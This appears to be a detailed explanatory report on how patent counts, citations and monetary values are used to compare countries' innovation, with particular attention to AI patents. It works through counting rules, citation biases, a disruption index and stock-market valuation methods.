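Suppose the Korean company with the method for shrinking neural networks has a laboratory in Toronto. Two engineers there and one in Seoul develop the method, and the company registers the patent in the name of its Irish subsidiary. The patent counts as Canadian and Korean by inventor, Irish by applicant, and Korean by parent company.

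Inventors' addresses show where the work took place, which is usually what a government wants to know when judging its universities or research spending. The applicant's address shows who owns the patent right, although companies can move ownership for tax reasons. The parent company's address comes closest to showing who controls the technology.

*Owning the Intelligence* (2025) compares counts by the applicant's country with counts by the parent company's country for AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023. It matches patents from Stanford's AI Index to a company database and defines a parent as a company that owns more than half of the applicant. Switching from applicant to parent lowers China's count by about 12,800 patents and the United States' by about 3,700, while the Cayman Islands' count rises from 1,753 to 11,862. Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese internet groups have their top holding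 companies in the Cayman Islands, which probably accounts for most of the change.

Counting patents by the parent company's country instead of the applicant's also changes the order of South Korea and Japan, from a Korean lead of 1,618 patents to a Japanese lead of 691. Neither lead is secure, because the database lists no applicant for about 17% of the patents.

Analysts must also decide how to credit the Toronto patent to its inventors' countries. Whole counting gives Canada and South Korea one patent each, while fractional counting gives Canada two thirds of a patent and South Korea one third. Whole counts show how many inventions a country contributed to, but their sum across countries exceeds the number of patents. Fractional counts add up to the correct total, but they assume that each inventor contributed equally, because no record shows how much each one contributed.

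The choice between whole and fractional counting matters most for countries whose inventors often work with people abroad. If 50 patents have only Canadian inventors and another 60 each have one Canadian among three inventors, Canada has 110 patents by whole counting and 70 by fractional counting. A country whose inventors work only with each other has the same total either way, so it rises relative to Canada under fractional counting.

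Groups of countries need their own counting rule. With whole counting, Roberge credits a patent by a French and a Croatian inventor to both countries, but only once to the European Union. *Owning the Intelligence* reports 16,689 AI patents for the EU, which appears to be the sum of the country totals without Denmark. The study's figures for the 27 member states add up to 17,021, and subtracting Denmark's 332 gives exactly 16,689. The omission is too small to affect the EU's rank, but adding up country totals also counts patents with owners in two member states twice.

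### Which year, and how to fill in the missing ones

Counting by priority date compares inventions of the same age, wherever their owners filed. Counting by filing date at a single office mixes inventions of different ages, because foreign applicants usually file there later than domestic ones, by up to 30 months if they use the PCT. In a field where filings double every year, a one-year delay halves the foreign count in any given year.

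Counts by either date are subject to truncation, the undercounting of recent years because some patents are not yet public or granted. At the end of 2026, a count of applications by priority year contains very little from after the middle of 2025. A count of grants by priority year stays incomplete for much longer. On a chart, truncation looks like a drop in the last few years, which readers can easily mistake for a fall in invention.

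Counting by year of publication or grant avoids the problem because each year is complete soon after it ends, but the figures describe older work. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), published in July, counts generative AI families by the year in which they first became public. It finds 18,862 families in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. Japan went from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025. Nearly 3,000 families came from SoftBank, which had filed virtually all of them in 2023. Japan's surge therefore appears in 2025 when families are counted by publication year, but would appear in 2023 if they were counted by filing year.

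Nowcasting estimates the missing part of recent years' counts from the patents already visible. The simplest method uses older years, whose counts are complete, to work out what share of patents was visible after the same delay. Suppose an office usually grants 60% of the patents it will ever grant from a year's applications within three years of filing. If it has so far granted 12,000 patents from the applications filed three years ago, the estimated total for that year is 12,000 / 0.6 = 20,000.

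This works only if the office's speed stays the same. If it has hired more examiners and now reaches 75% after three years, the true total is 12,000 / 0.75 = 16,000, and the nowcast is 25% too high.

Analysts can also use PCT applications to nowcast filings at a particular office. They can see these applications before the national filings that follow, so they can multiply the number of applications by the share of past ones that went on to that office. They need a separate share for each applicant country because American and Chinese applicants use the system differently.

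Any such method does badly when filing behaviour changes suddenly. An analyst estimating Japan's 2023 generative AI filings at the end of 2024 would have scaled up the few that were public, and using a ratio from earlier years would have missed SoftBank's 3,000 filings.

### A worked procedure

The *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* have two sets of patent figures, one for patents granted by the USPTO and one for families with a grant anywhere in the world. A consultancy called Science-Metrix prepared them. For the worldwide figures, its method as Roberge describes it comes down to four steps:

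1. The team takes invention patents from the spring 2025 edition of PATSTAT. It groups them into INPADOC families, the broad kind that includes indirectly linked documents, and keeps the families with at least one grant.
2. It assigns each family to the year of its first grant.
3. It looks for the inventors' countries on the family's first application. If that application does not list them, it searches the family's other documents, and then the owners' addresses. As a last resort, it uses the country of the patent office.
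4. It divides the family equally among the inventors' addresses, and equally among the technical fields to which the family's classification codes belong.

Suppose a patent family has two American inventors and one Canadian, and seven classification codes, five in computer technology and two in control systems. Each field gets half of the patent, regardless of how many codes it has. The United States gets a third of a patent in each field and Canada a sixth, and the four fractions add up to one.

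The first application can be hard to find. American inventors often start with a provisional application, a cheap document that secures an early date and that the office does not publish. PATSTAT has only a stub for it, which lists the office, date and document type but no names or codes. Analysts who rely on the first application alone miss every family that begins with a stub. Roberge puts the loss at about 15% of all families, but the figures given, 3 million out of 35 million, come to about 9%.

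The loss is heaviest for the United States and some European countries, and for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, where the vast majority of recent families start with a provisional application. Science-Metrix deals with this by using the first ordinary application in the family instead. Without this step, the United States would look noticeably less inventive.

PATSTAT also has incomplete data from the Indian office. This makes little difference while most of that office's grants go to foreigners, but it will matter more as the Indian share rises. For Italy, PATSTAT does not reliably show which applications succeeded, so Science-Metrix counts applications instead, which makes Italy look slightly more inventive than it is. Italian output also appears to fall in 2024 because many applications from that year were not yet public in the spring 2025 data.

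### How the rankings change

Applicants from China filed 1.9 million of the 3.9 million patent applications that WIPO counted in 2025, according to Xinhua. The table compares these totals with the results of other counting rules. It also includes AI patent applications in Europe, from the EPO's *Insight into computer technologies*.

| What is counted | Period | Leaders, in order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
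| **All technologies** | | | |
| Applications, by receiving office | 2024 | China 1.8 million; US 603,194; Japan 306,855; South Korea 246,245; EPO 199,402 | WIPO |
| Applications, by applicant's country | 2025 | China 1.9 million; US 489,766; Japan 466,301; South Korea 319,210; Germany 132,714 | Xinhua |
| Families, by applicant's country | 2022 | China nearly 70%; Japan 8.1%; South Korea 6.9%; US 6.8%; Germany 2.1% | WIPO |
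| PCT applications, by applicant's country | 2025 | China 73,718; US 52,617; Japan 47,922; South Korea 25,016; Germany 16,441 | WIPO |
| Applications filed abroad | 2024 | US 231,536; Japan 181,963; China 123,714; South Korea 99,936; Germany 68,378 | WIPO |
| Foreign-oriented families | 2020–21 | US 20.6%; Japan 18%; China 12.4%; South Korea 8.5%; Germany 7.1% | WIPO |
| **AI** | | | |
| Grants, by office (two offices only) | 2023 | China 183,302; US 48,197 | Fang and colleagues |
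| Grants, by applicant's country | 2010–23 | China 220,463; US 80,371; South Korea 38,054; Japan 36,436; Germany 6,971 (EU 16,689) | *Owning the Intelligence* |
| Grants, by parent company's country | 2010–23 | China 207,678; US 76,676; Japan 38,976; South Korea 38,285; Cayman Islands 11,862 | *Owning the Intelligence* |
| Generative AI families, by inventor's country | 2014–25 | China; US; Japan; South Korea; India | WIPO |
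| Applications at the EPO | 2025 | Europe, with over a third; US close behind | EPO |

In the rows for all technologies, China leads whenever home filings are counted, and the United States leads when only foreign filings are. PCT applications fall between home and foreign filings, since they are international in form but many never proceed past the international stage. Application counts make European countries look weaker than they should, because a single EPO application can lead to protection in dozens of countries but counts only once.

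The AI figures of Fang and colleagues compare patent offices rather than Chinese and American inventors. Foreigners file about one in ten applications at the Chinese office and more than half at the USPTO, though their share of AI applications at the USPTO is smaller. In the comparison of four AI rules described earlier, American owners held between 62% and 75% of the AI patents the USPTO granted from 1990 to 2019. If similar shares held in 2023, Chinese owners received about 165,000 AI patents at home and American owners received 30,000 to 36,000, a ratio of about five to one. The ratio between the offices was less than four to one.

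The running total of AI patents is higher in the United States (876,668) than in China (651,630). But the American count starts in 1976 and the Chinese count in 2010, so the American total covers 34 more years.

The total of 651,630 for China is also almost three times the figure in *Owning the Intelligence* for Chinese applicants over the same years. Foreign owners at the Chinese office and missing applicant data explain some of the difference, but subtracting a tenth for the first and 17% for the second would still leave more than twice the figure in the paper. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the rule for what counts as AI.

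In generative AI, inventors in China account for over 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 families published in 2024 and 2025. A family counts once for each country where it has an inventor, so the country totals overlap slightly. Only about 9% of the families published in 2025 cover two or more jurisdictions. WIPO attributes this partly to Chinese applicants filing mainly at home and partly to the patents being recent, since many owners have yet to decide where else to file. WIPO gives the number of these international families only for the world as a whole, 3,297 in 2025, so it is not clear whether the United States would overtake China in generative AI if only international families were counted, as it does overall.

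Europe's narrow lead in AI filings at the EPO is largely due to home bias. The EPO is the home office for European companies, so the lead is weak evidence of European strength in AI. The lead is also shrinking. American AI filings at the EPO grew by 26.4% in 2025 and European ones by 2.6%. Because Europe still led in 2025, American filings in 2024 were at most about 81% of the European total. Another year of growth at these rates would put the United States ahead. American applicants already lead in machine learning and pattern recognition, while Europeans are well ahead in image and video recognition.

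The EPO's "Europe" also includes the United Kingdom, where AI filings grew by 28.8%. The EU total in *Owning the Intelligence* excludes the UK, whose 2,517 patents would raise it by 15%.

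## Weighting patents by citations

Most of the rankings in the last section give a patent on a minor interface change the same weight as one that opens up a field, although patents differ enormously in value. *Patent Quality* (Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2021) examines US patents granted from 2001 to 2004. Based on stock-price reactions, the median patent of a listed company was worth an estimated $3.2 million, the average $12 million and the most valuable $2.1 billion. Owners let 13% of the patents lapse at the first renewal fee.

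Economists usually deal with this by giving more weight to patents that later patents cite. Citation data are free to collect, and citations, like patent values, are spread very unequally. In the ten years after grant, the median patent in the same group received two citations from other applicants, and the most cited received 569.

### Weighted counts, windows and averages

The simplest weighted count, which Trajtenberg used in his 1990 study of CT scanners, is a sum over all the patents of a firm or country:

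weighted count = Σ (1 + C)

Here C is the number of forward citations a patent has received. The 1 keeps patents without citations in the total.

Older patents have had longer to collect citations, so citation-weighted counts favour countries that started patenting early. A fixed citation window removes this advantage by counting only the citations each patent receives in a set period, such as the first five years after publication.

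Fields differ too, because some cite much more than others. Normalised citations allow for both age and field:

normalised citations = C / average C of patents in the same field and year

A score of 1 is average. The last common measure is the share of a country's patents that are among the top 10% or 1% most cited in their field and year. A country at the world average has 1% of its patents in the top 1%.

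Suppose country X owns the first patent in this table and country Y owns the other two.

| Patent | Granted | Citations so far | Citations in first three years | Average citations so far, same field and year | Normalised citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012 | 24 | 5 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Gearbox | 2016 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Neural network training | 2022 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |

Y leads two to one in the simple patent count. With the weight 1 + C, X leads 25 to 14, because its patent is old and belongs to a field where citations are common. Counting only citations within a three-year window, Y leads 8 to 6. The normalised scores total 4.5 for Y and 1.2 for X, whose patent is cited only slightly more than others of its kind.

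Normalisation sets the average score in every field and year to 1, so normalised citations cannot show whether AI patents matter more on average than gearbox patents, or whether inventions are getting better over time. The scores also depend on how broadly the analyst defines each field. If neural network patents attract far more citations than other computer technology patents and the analyst treats computer technology as one field, an ordinary neural network patent will get a high score.

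Top shares have a different weakness in that trivial patents lower them. If 20 of a country's 1,000 patents are in the top 1% by citations, its share is 2%. If its firms then file 1,000 trivial patents, the share falls to 1%, although the country still has the same 20 top patents. It is therefore worth reporting the number of top patents as well as the share.

*Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* includes top-1% shares for the first time. According to Roberge, the team scores each US patent against others in the same WIPO field and grant year and selects the top 1% in each year. For worldwide figures, it counts citations between patent families, so if the American and European versions of an invention both cite the same earlier patent, that counts as one citation.

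### Evidence that citations carry information

Trajtenberg's weighted counts closely followed his separate estimate of what users gained from new scanners. Plain counts followed research spending instead, which supports the view that they measure effort more than results. He also found that the best weights rose faster than the number of citations, so a patent with 20 citations was worth more than twice as much as one with 10.

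Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) looked beyond a single technology, using the patents and citations of listed American companies from 1963 to 1995. They found that one extra citation per patent was associated with a market value about 3% higher. *Global Technological Impact in Cross-Country Comparison* (Mueller and Boeing, 2024) cites research by Gambardella and colleagues, which found that citations track the economic value of patents more closely than the number of claims or the size of the patent family does.

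These results hold on average, so they justify using citations to compare large groups of patents, but a single patent with eight citations may easily be worth less than one with three. They also come mostly from twentieth-century American patents, and citing habits have changed since.

### Who adds the citations

In 2006 Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman showed that examiners add about two thirds of the citations on the average US patent, and all of them on 40% of patents. A citation therefore may not mean that the inventor learned from the earlier patent, or had even heard of it.

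This is a serious objection to using citations to trace knowledge from one inventor to another, but it matters less when they are used to measure a patent's importance. An examiner who repeatedly cites the same patent to limit newcomers' claims shows that it covers technology others also want to patent. Mueller and Boeing cite a study by Hegde and Sampat, which found that examiners' citations are more strongly related to private value than applicants' citations.

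US rules require applicants to list every relevant document they know of, so some list hundreds to be safe. In the data of Higham and colleagues, the median patent lists one earlier patent from the applicant and four from the examiner, but the averages are 7.2 and 5.0. One patent lists 747 from the applicant. Because some applicants cite in bulk, examiners add only about 41% of all citations (5.0 out of 12.2), although they add most of the citations on a typical patent.

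Jeffrey Kuhn, Kenneth Younge and Alan Marco reported in 2020 that a small minority of patent applications had come to generate a large majority of US citations, and that citing and cited patents had become less similar in content. Suppose a company attaches the same list of 200 documents to each of 50 related applications. It makes 10,000 citations, and each document gains 50, compared with a median of two from all other applicants in ten years. A country whose patents happen to be on such lists looks very influential.

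Counting only examiners' citations avoids most of this. Counting citations between patent families helps when the related applications belong to one family, but not when the company has filed them as separate inventions.

Citation counts also depend on the patent office. Mueller and Boeing report that, for the same set of triadic families, the USPTO cites about three times as many patents as the EPO does. Examiners tend to cite patents from their own country. A country whose companies file mainly in the United States will therefore collect more citations than an equally inventive country whose companies file mainly in Europe.

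### Citations that have yet to arrive

A patent granted last year has hardly any citations, so analysts often scale up the citation counts of recent patents. Suppose that software patents receive half of their lifetime citations within five years and drug patents receive a quarter. If a software patent and a drug patent will each eventually have 20 citations, then after five years the software patent has ten and the drug patent has five. An analyst who assumes that both have received the average share, 37.5%, would estimate 26.7 lifetime citations for the software patent and 13.3 for the drug patent. Using one average for both fields makes the software patent look twice as good, although both will receive the same number of citations.

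Dividing by the average for the field as well as the year would correct the error in this example. But Josh Lerner and Amit Seru showed in *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* that errors can remain after the usual corrections when analysts add up patents by firm. The mix of inventors changes over time as patenting shifts towards particular technologies and regions, and missing patents and citations affect these groups differently. The resulting errors are correlated with firms' characteristics, so a study might find that some type of firm has become more innovative when its patents are only being cited sooner.

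A fixed window is safer than scaling up citation counts, if the window has closed for every patent in the sample. But this excludes recent patents. Mueller and Boeing use a three-year window and a database from March 2021, so the latest inventions they can include are from 2017. At the end of 2026, a study with a five-year window has to stop at patents published in 2021, before the boom in generative AI.

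Short citation windows also yield few citations. In Mueller and Boeing's data, only 10.1% of PCT applications received a citation from another country within three years, and most of those received exactly one. Being in the top 10% therefore means little more than having been cited at all.

### Measures of quality that disagree

Higham and colleagues tested whether citations, renewals and stock-market values identify roughly the same patents, as they would if they all measured the same thing.

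They used four outcomes for patents granted from 2001 to 2004: citations from applicants, citations from examiners, estimated stock-market value, and whether the owner renewed the patent to full term. They excluded citations by the owner's own later patents, about 10% of the total. For the first three outcomes, a patent counted as high-quality if it was in the top 10%. That cutoff could not work for renewal because owners renew about half of all patents to full term, so the team started from the patents that owners gave up at the first fee.

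The USPTO sends each application to an art unit, a group of examiners who specialise in one kind of technology. For each quality measure, the team then paired every high-quality patent with the one whose text was most similar among patents that were not high-quality on that measure. Both patents in a pair had to come from the same art unit and grant year. The team then checked how often patents in each group scored highly on the other measures. They did this separately for 249 art units, so that a pattern in semiconductors would not hide a different one in toys.

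Patents with many citations from applicants generally had many from examiners too, and this was the strongest agreement between any two measures. It suggests that the two kinds of citation partly reflect the same thing, although they come from different sources. Renewal had a small but consistently positive association with the other three measures. Stock-market values hardly agreed with citations.

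The last result may be partly due to the stock-market estimates, which cover only listed companies and are probably noisy for patents of modest value. But that can't explain the weak overlap between citations and renewals. Higham and colleagues conclude that quality has several dimensions, which no single measure can capture. They also warn against averaging several indicators into a composite score, because it may combine measures that move in opposite directions. Governments should use citations to find out which inventions others build on, but citations are a much weaker guide to which patents earn money.

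In 2013, David Abrams, Ufuk Akcigit and Jillian Grennan compared citations with revenue for individual patents held by companies that make money by licensing patents rather than by selling products. Citations rose with value at first, but the most valuable patents had fewer citations than those of medium value. They argue that some patents are valuable because they discourage competitors from working in an area, which leaves few later patents to cite them.

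The licensing companies' patents may not be typical. But if the pattern is general, citation weights fail for the few most valuable patents, which hold most of the total value. The pattern also appears to be stronger in fast-moving fields and among corporate patents, and much of software fits that description.

### Why American patents seemed less disruptive

A citation count does not distinguish patents that improve on existing technology from patents that replace it. The CD (consolidation and disruption) index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, attempts to do so. It is based on whether later patents cite the patent being scored, called the focal patent, or its predecessors, the earlier patents that the focal patent cites.

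CD = (N_F − N_C) / (N_F + N_P + N_C)

N_F is the number of later patents that cite the focal patent but none of its predecessors, N_C the number that cite both, and N_P the number that cite only predecessors. The index runs from −1 to 1. The idea is that later inventors will cite an invention without its predecessors if it makes the earlier technology obsolete, and will cite both if it merely adds to that technology.

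Researchers usually compute the index from USPTO data. Rutzer, Filimonovic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries*, calculated it this way by country and found, oddly, that the average American patent was less disruptive than the average patent from Japan, South Korea, China or any major European country.

They attribute most of this to missing citations. Suppose a Japanese company patents an invention in Japan and the United States, and the invention builds on older Japanese patents with no American counterpart. A dataset restricted to inventions with US patents omits those older patents. A later patent that cites both the invention and its predecessors then appears to cite only the invention, so it is counted in N_F instead of N_C. American inventors mostly build on patents in the dataset, so few of their citations are missing.

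A small example shows how strong the effect is. If N_F = 2, N_C = 6 and N_P = 2, then:

CD = (2 − 6) / 10 = −0.4

The invention consolidates earlier work. If three of the six combined citations lose their link to earlier work, N_F rises to 5 and N_C falls to 3:

CD = (5 − 3) / 10 = +0.2

The invention now looks disruptive even though no later inventor has done anything differently. Each misplaced citation raises N_F − N_C by two, because it adds one to N_F and takes one from N_C.

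If the three patents had lost their link to the focal patent instead, they would have moved to N_P and the index would be −0.1. If they had been missing altogether, it would be −1/7, or about −0.14. If the two patents in N_P had been missing, it would fall to −4/8, or −0.5. Missing data can therefore raise or lower the index, and only a comparison with fuller data can show which effect is larger.

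Rutzer and colleagues made that comparison for patent families published from 1990 to 2015 that include at least one US patent. They scored each family twice over the same five-year window, first using only citations recorded by the USPTO between families with US patents, then adding citations recorded by all the offices in PATSTAT. Because the inventions are the same, the difference between the scores comes only from the citation data. They then used a regression to separate this difference from real differences between countries, adjusting for field, year, team size, number of earlier patents cited and completeness of the records.

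The table gives each country's average difference from the United States. For scale, the average for US patents in the fuller data is 0.025.

| Inventor's country | USPTO citations only | Due to missing citations | Worldwide citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | +0.050 | 0.037 | +0.013 |
| South Korea | +0.041 | 0.031 | +0.010 |
| China | +0.028 | 0.021 | +0.007 |
| France | +0.025 | 0.028 | −0.003 |
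| Switzerland | +0.020 | 0.029 | −0.009 |
| Germany | +0.019 | 0.028 | −0.009 |
| Italy | +0.014 | 0.022 | −0.008 |
| Netherlands | +0.010 | 0.020 | −0.010 |
| United Kingdom | +0.007 | 0.018 | −0.011 |
| Sweden | +0.006 | 0.016 | −0.010 |

The missing citations amount to between 0.016 (Sweden) and 0.037 (Japan), or 64% to 148% of the US mean. Once they are restored, the United States moves ahead of every European country in the table. The Asian countries stay ahead, but their lead shrinks to about a quarter of its original size. Rutzer and colleagues suspect that fuller data would narrow it further, because PATSTAT's records of citations at Asian offices still have gaps.

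The size of the bias is the most robust result. It hardly changes without the regression's adjustments for team size and number of citations, or with a ten-year window, and it appears in all six groups of technologies, including IT. The new ranking is less robust, since France is level with the United States without those adjustments. The differences between countries are also small compared with the variation between individual patents. The British shortfall of 0.011 is less than a tenth of the standard deviation, so many British patents are more disruptive than the average American one.

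The ranking changes again when the sample contains only triadic families. The bias persists, but after correction the United States leads only some European countries, including the United Kingdom, while others remain level with it or slightly ahead. Rutzer and colleagues think this is because the filter removes many digital inventions. In the 2010s, IT made up 30% of the full sample and 17% of the triadic one. European rules on software may also keep out some American inventions. This explanation is plausible, but it means the American lead over Europe depends partly on which inventions are in the sample.

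USPTO citations are good enough for studies that cover only American inventors, because the bias for the United States is close to zero. Any comparison between countries needs the worldwide citations.

### Citations to AI patents

*Owning the Intelligence* found that American AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023 had received 1,147,971 citations, nearly 47% of the world total. Chinese patents had received 651,202 and Japanese patents 212,548. China had 2.7 times as many patents as the United States and averaged about three citations per patent, compared with about 14 for the United States.

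These totals are not normalised and do not use a fixed citation window. Chinese patents are newer on average, which accounts for some of the gap. The study deals with age in a separate analysis of the time to a patent's first citation, using the Kaplan–Meier method. This method is best known from medical research, where it estimates survival when some patients leave a trial early. At each age, it considers only the patents old enough to have reached that age, so it does not count recent patents as failures just because they are recent.

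About 15% of American AI patents remain uncited in the long run, compared with about 37% of Chinese and 40% of South Korean ones. Chinese patents receive citations about as quickly as Japanese and European ones for about two years, then more slowly. Patent age therefore does not fully explain the citation gap between the United States and China.

Whether a patent is cited is a separate question from whether it displaces earlier technology, so *Owning the Intelligence* is wrong to infer from the high uncited shares of Chinese and South Korean AI patents that they are less disruptive. Rutzer and colleagues found Chinese and South Korean patents slightly more disruptive than American ones, although their sample covers all technologies and only inventions with a US patent, which for China are a small and probably superior selection. Even so, the uncited shares are better evidence of how many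 patents attract no interest than of how radical the rest are.

### How much home bias explains

Inventors everywhere cite their compatriots more than they cite foreigners, so a country with many patents generates many citations to itself. *Owning the Intelligence* includes a matrix of which countries cite which, which makes it possible to remove domestic citations. The matrix covers the United States, China, Japan, the EU and South Korea, which together account for about 93% of citations to AI patents.

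| Cited patents from | Share of citations from all five | Share after removing domestic citations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 49% | 46% |
| China | 30% | 7% |
| Japan | 9% | 20% |
| EU | 6% | 16% |
| South Korea | 6% | 11% |

The American share barely moves. China's falls from 30% to 7%, because 93% of the citations to its AI patents come from Chinese patents.

Removing domestic citations is not quite fair to the United States either, because American patents lose the citations from American inventors, who cite more than anyone else, while European patents keep them. A fairer test compares two countries using only citations from third countries. For example, a comparison of the United States with the EU counts only citations from China, Japan and South Korea. The next table gives third-country citations per patent, using the study's own patent counts.

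| United States compared with | Citations per patent from all five | American lead | Citations per patent from third countries | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.0 and 2.9 | 4.5 times | 1.8 and 0.08 | 23 times |
| South Korea | 13.0 and 3.1 | 4.1 times | 3.0 and 1.0 | 3.1 times |
| Japan | 13.0 and 5.4 | 2.4 times | 2.9 and 1.5 | 1.9 times |
| EU | 13.0 and 7.1 | 1.8 times | 2.8 and 2.1 | 1.4 times |

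Domestic citations explain about half of the American advantage over the EU and a good part of the advantage over Japan and South Korea, but counting them hides the advantage over China. Chinese AI patents are rarely cited outside China. They cite American AI patents about five times as often as American patents cite them, which fits the finding of Fang and colleagues that Chinese AI inventors rely heavily on American technology.

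This test cannot remove a second kind of home bias. A Korean company that files in the United States has to list the relevant documents it knows of, and an American examiner adds more, many of them American. The matrix records all of these as Korean citations. This favors the United States, because companies from around the world file there and its patents have the longest lists of references. Chinese inventions receive fewer foreign citations, because nearly all of them exist only as Chinese documents, which a foreign examiner is less likely to find.

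Mueller and Boeing avoid much of this by using only the citations in the international search reports on PCT applications. The offices that write these reports follow one set of rules, under which the USPTO, the EPO and the Japanese office cite at very similar rates. Mueller and Boeing also exclude domestic citations and citations by the same applicant.

For inventions from 2012 to 2017, the average American application received 0.242 foreign citations within three years, compared with 0.230 for South Korea, 0.128 for Europe, 0.084 for China and 0.083 for Japan. The American average is therefore about three times China's, even with domestic citations excluded and a common procedure used. These figures cover all technologies, and Mueller and Boeing did not examine AI separately because its widespread use was too recent.

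The second measure is the balance of citations between two countries. It is the number of citations a country receives from a partner minus the number it gives to that partner, divided by the sum of the two and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the countries depend on each other equally. The United States scores +48 against China, +22 against Europe and +19 against Japan.

The same formula applied to the AI matrix gives the United States a balance of +68 against China, but −8 against the EU and −11 against Japan. Some of the difference may be real, since the matrix covers AI and later years. But American patents contain so many references that they cite European and Japanese patents more often than those patents cite them, and this alone could turn a positive balance negative. Subtracting one country's citations from another's is a valid comparison only if both countries cite in the same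 way.

Two institutions have publicised earlier results from this research. *USA Maintains Lead over China in Key Technologies*, a press release from ZEW, the German economic research institute where Boeing worked on the study, concludes that China is not about to overtake the United States. *Patents & the geoeconomics of innovation*, an article by Mueller for her French business school, IÉSEG, reports that other regions take up American inventions almost twice as often as European ones, and that the American advantage over Japan and Korea is even greater.

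The European comparison matches the newer figures. The comparison with Japan and Korea holds only because the article treats them as a single region, with a combined average of about 0.117. South Korea alone is nearly level with the United States. Its figure benefits from its small share of PCT applications, because 94% come from outside Korea and can therefore supply a foreign citation, whereas only 75% come from outside the United States. Allowing for this would put the United States about 30% ahead, but adjusting for the number of claims puts South Korea ahead, so the order of the two is uncertain.

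Language may account for some of China's remaining deficit. Mueller and Boeing found that patents received more citations if their full text became available in English during the three years. Allowing for this reduced China's deficit against Europe by about a third, from 0.097 citations per application to 0.065. Language probably explains at most a third of the deficit, because companies pay for translation mainly when they want protection abroad, and they are more likely to want that for their best inventions.

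## Putting a money value on patents and linking them to productivity

Citations show which inventions others build on, but a government that wants to compare its companies' patents with its research budget needs their value in money. Patents seldom sell at public prices, so economists infer their value from whether owners keep paying renewal fees, how much investors pay for firms with many patents, and how a firm's share price moves when the patent office grants it a patent.

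### Renewal fees

Suppose a large company has 100 US patents and lets 20 lapse at each of the three renewal fees, and the other 40 run to full term. The first 20 to lapse were worth less to the company than the first fee, $2,150, and the 40 it kept were worth more than the last fee, $8,280, when it fell due. Economists estimate the distribution of patent values that would produce this pattern of lapses, then calculate the average value.

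Renewal data are weakest for the most valuable patents. Owners will pay the last renewal fee on a patent worth $10,000 and on one worth $1 billion, so the estimated average depends on the distribution of values the analyst assumes. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, estimated values for 1.8 million US patents from share prices, and in their figures the top tenth hold at least 37% of the total value. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, add that renewals cannot give fine-grained values for individual patents. Still, renewal data cover every owner, including universities and start-ups that have no share price.

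### The market value of firms

In 1981 Griliches began comparing firms' stock-market values with their accounts. The usual model is:

V = q × (A + γK)

A firm's market value can be modeled as V = q(A + γK), where A is its physical assets, K is its stock of patents, γ is the value of one patent relative to a dollar of physical assets, and q reflects how highly investors value firms in general. If a firm has $1 billion of physical assets, 500 patents and a market value of $1.5 billion, and q is 1, each patent is worth $1 million. Economists estimate γ by regression across many firms, and often add each firm's citations per patent as another variable.

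Old patents lose value, so K is usually a depreciated total:

K this year = (1 − d) × K last year + new patents

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) sets the depreciation rate d at both 10% and 15%, as is common. A firm that receives 100 patents a year eventually has a stock of 1,000 at 10% depreciation but only 667 at 15%, so the same market value implies a different value per patent.

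A bigger problem, especially for software, is that investors also pay for code, data, users and skilled staff, which are not counted as physical assets. If firms with more patents also have more of these, the estimated value of patents will include their value too. The method also gives only an average per firm. Ariel Pakes came closer to valuing single patents in 1985 by studying unexpected changes in patenting at 120 firms between 1968 and 1975. One unexpected patent was associated with a rise of about $810,000 in market value.

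### Share prices on the day of grant

The method of Kogan and colleagues puts a separate value on each patent. The US patent office announces grants on Tuesdays. For each grant, they take the firm's return from Tuesday to Thursday, subtract the return of the whole market, and estimate how much of the remainder came from the patent. They then convert that part into dollars:

ξ = 1/(1 − π) × 1/N × E[v | R] × M

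Here ξ is the value of one patent, M is the firm's market value on the day before the grant, and N is the number of patents the firm receives that day. R is the firm's return above the market's, E[v | R] is the part of R that the method attributes to the patents, and π is the chance of success investors had already expected.

The first term corrects for the fact that investors partly expect the grant. If they put the chance of a grant at 56%, the share price already includes 56% of the patent's value, and the grant adds the other 44%. Dividing that gain by 0.44, or multiplying it by 2.27, gives the full value. The 56% is the average success rate for US applications from 1991 to 2001, and Kogan and colleagues use it for all firms and years. For a firm that wins 80% of its applications, the multiplier should be 5, not 2.27.

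Estimating E[v | R] is harder, because over three days a share price moves for many reasons. Kogan and colleagues find that squared returns are about 1.5% larger around grants than at other times. From this they infer a signal-to-noise ratio, δ, of 0.0145, which they assume is the same for every firm. They also assume that a patent cannot reduce a firm's value. This gives:

E[v | R] = δR + √δ σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), with a = −√δ R / σ

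Here σ is the typical size of the firm's price movements unrelated to the patent, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

For a firm whose shares typically move by 3% in three days for reasons unrelated to patents, the formula attributes a return of 0.30% to the patent if the shares rise 3% after a grant, 0.29% if they stay flat, and 0.27% if they fall 3%. The market's response therefore has little effect on the estimate, which mostly reflects how volatile and how large the firm is.

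The allowance for noise also lowers the estimated value of successful patents. When Amazon received a patent in November 2001 on using shopping carts to generate recommendations, its shares rose 34% in two days, adding $900 million to its market value. If Amazon's shares typically moved 10% in three days at the time, the formula attributes a gain of only about 1.2% to the patent. That comes to roughly $70 million after scaling, assuming it was Amazon's only grant that day.

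Kogan and colleagues also describe an IBM patent on reserving a place in the queue for an aircraft toilet. It had 21 citations, enough for the top 20% of its year, but IBM let it lapse, and IBM's stock return around the grant was slightly negative. They conclude that their method would assign the patent little value. But the formula produces a positive estimate even from a slightly negative return and multiplies it by IBM's very large market value, so the result may not be small.

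### The effect of firm size

Suppose two firms each receive ten patents on the same Tuesday, and the method attributes a 0.01% return to the patents in both cases.

| | Firm worth $1 trillion | Firm worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed return in dollars | $100 million | $100,000 |
| After multiplying by 2.27 | $227 million | $227,000 |
| Value per patent | $22.7 million | $22,700 |

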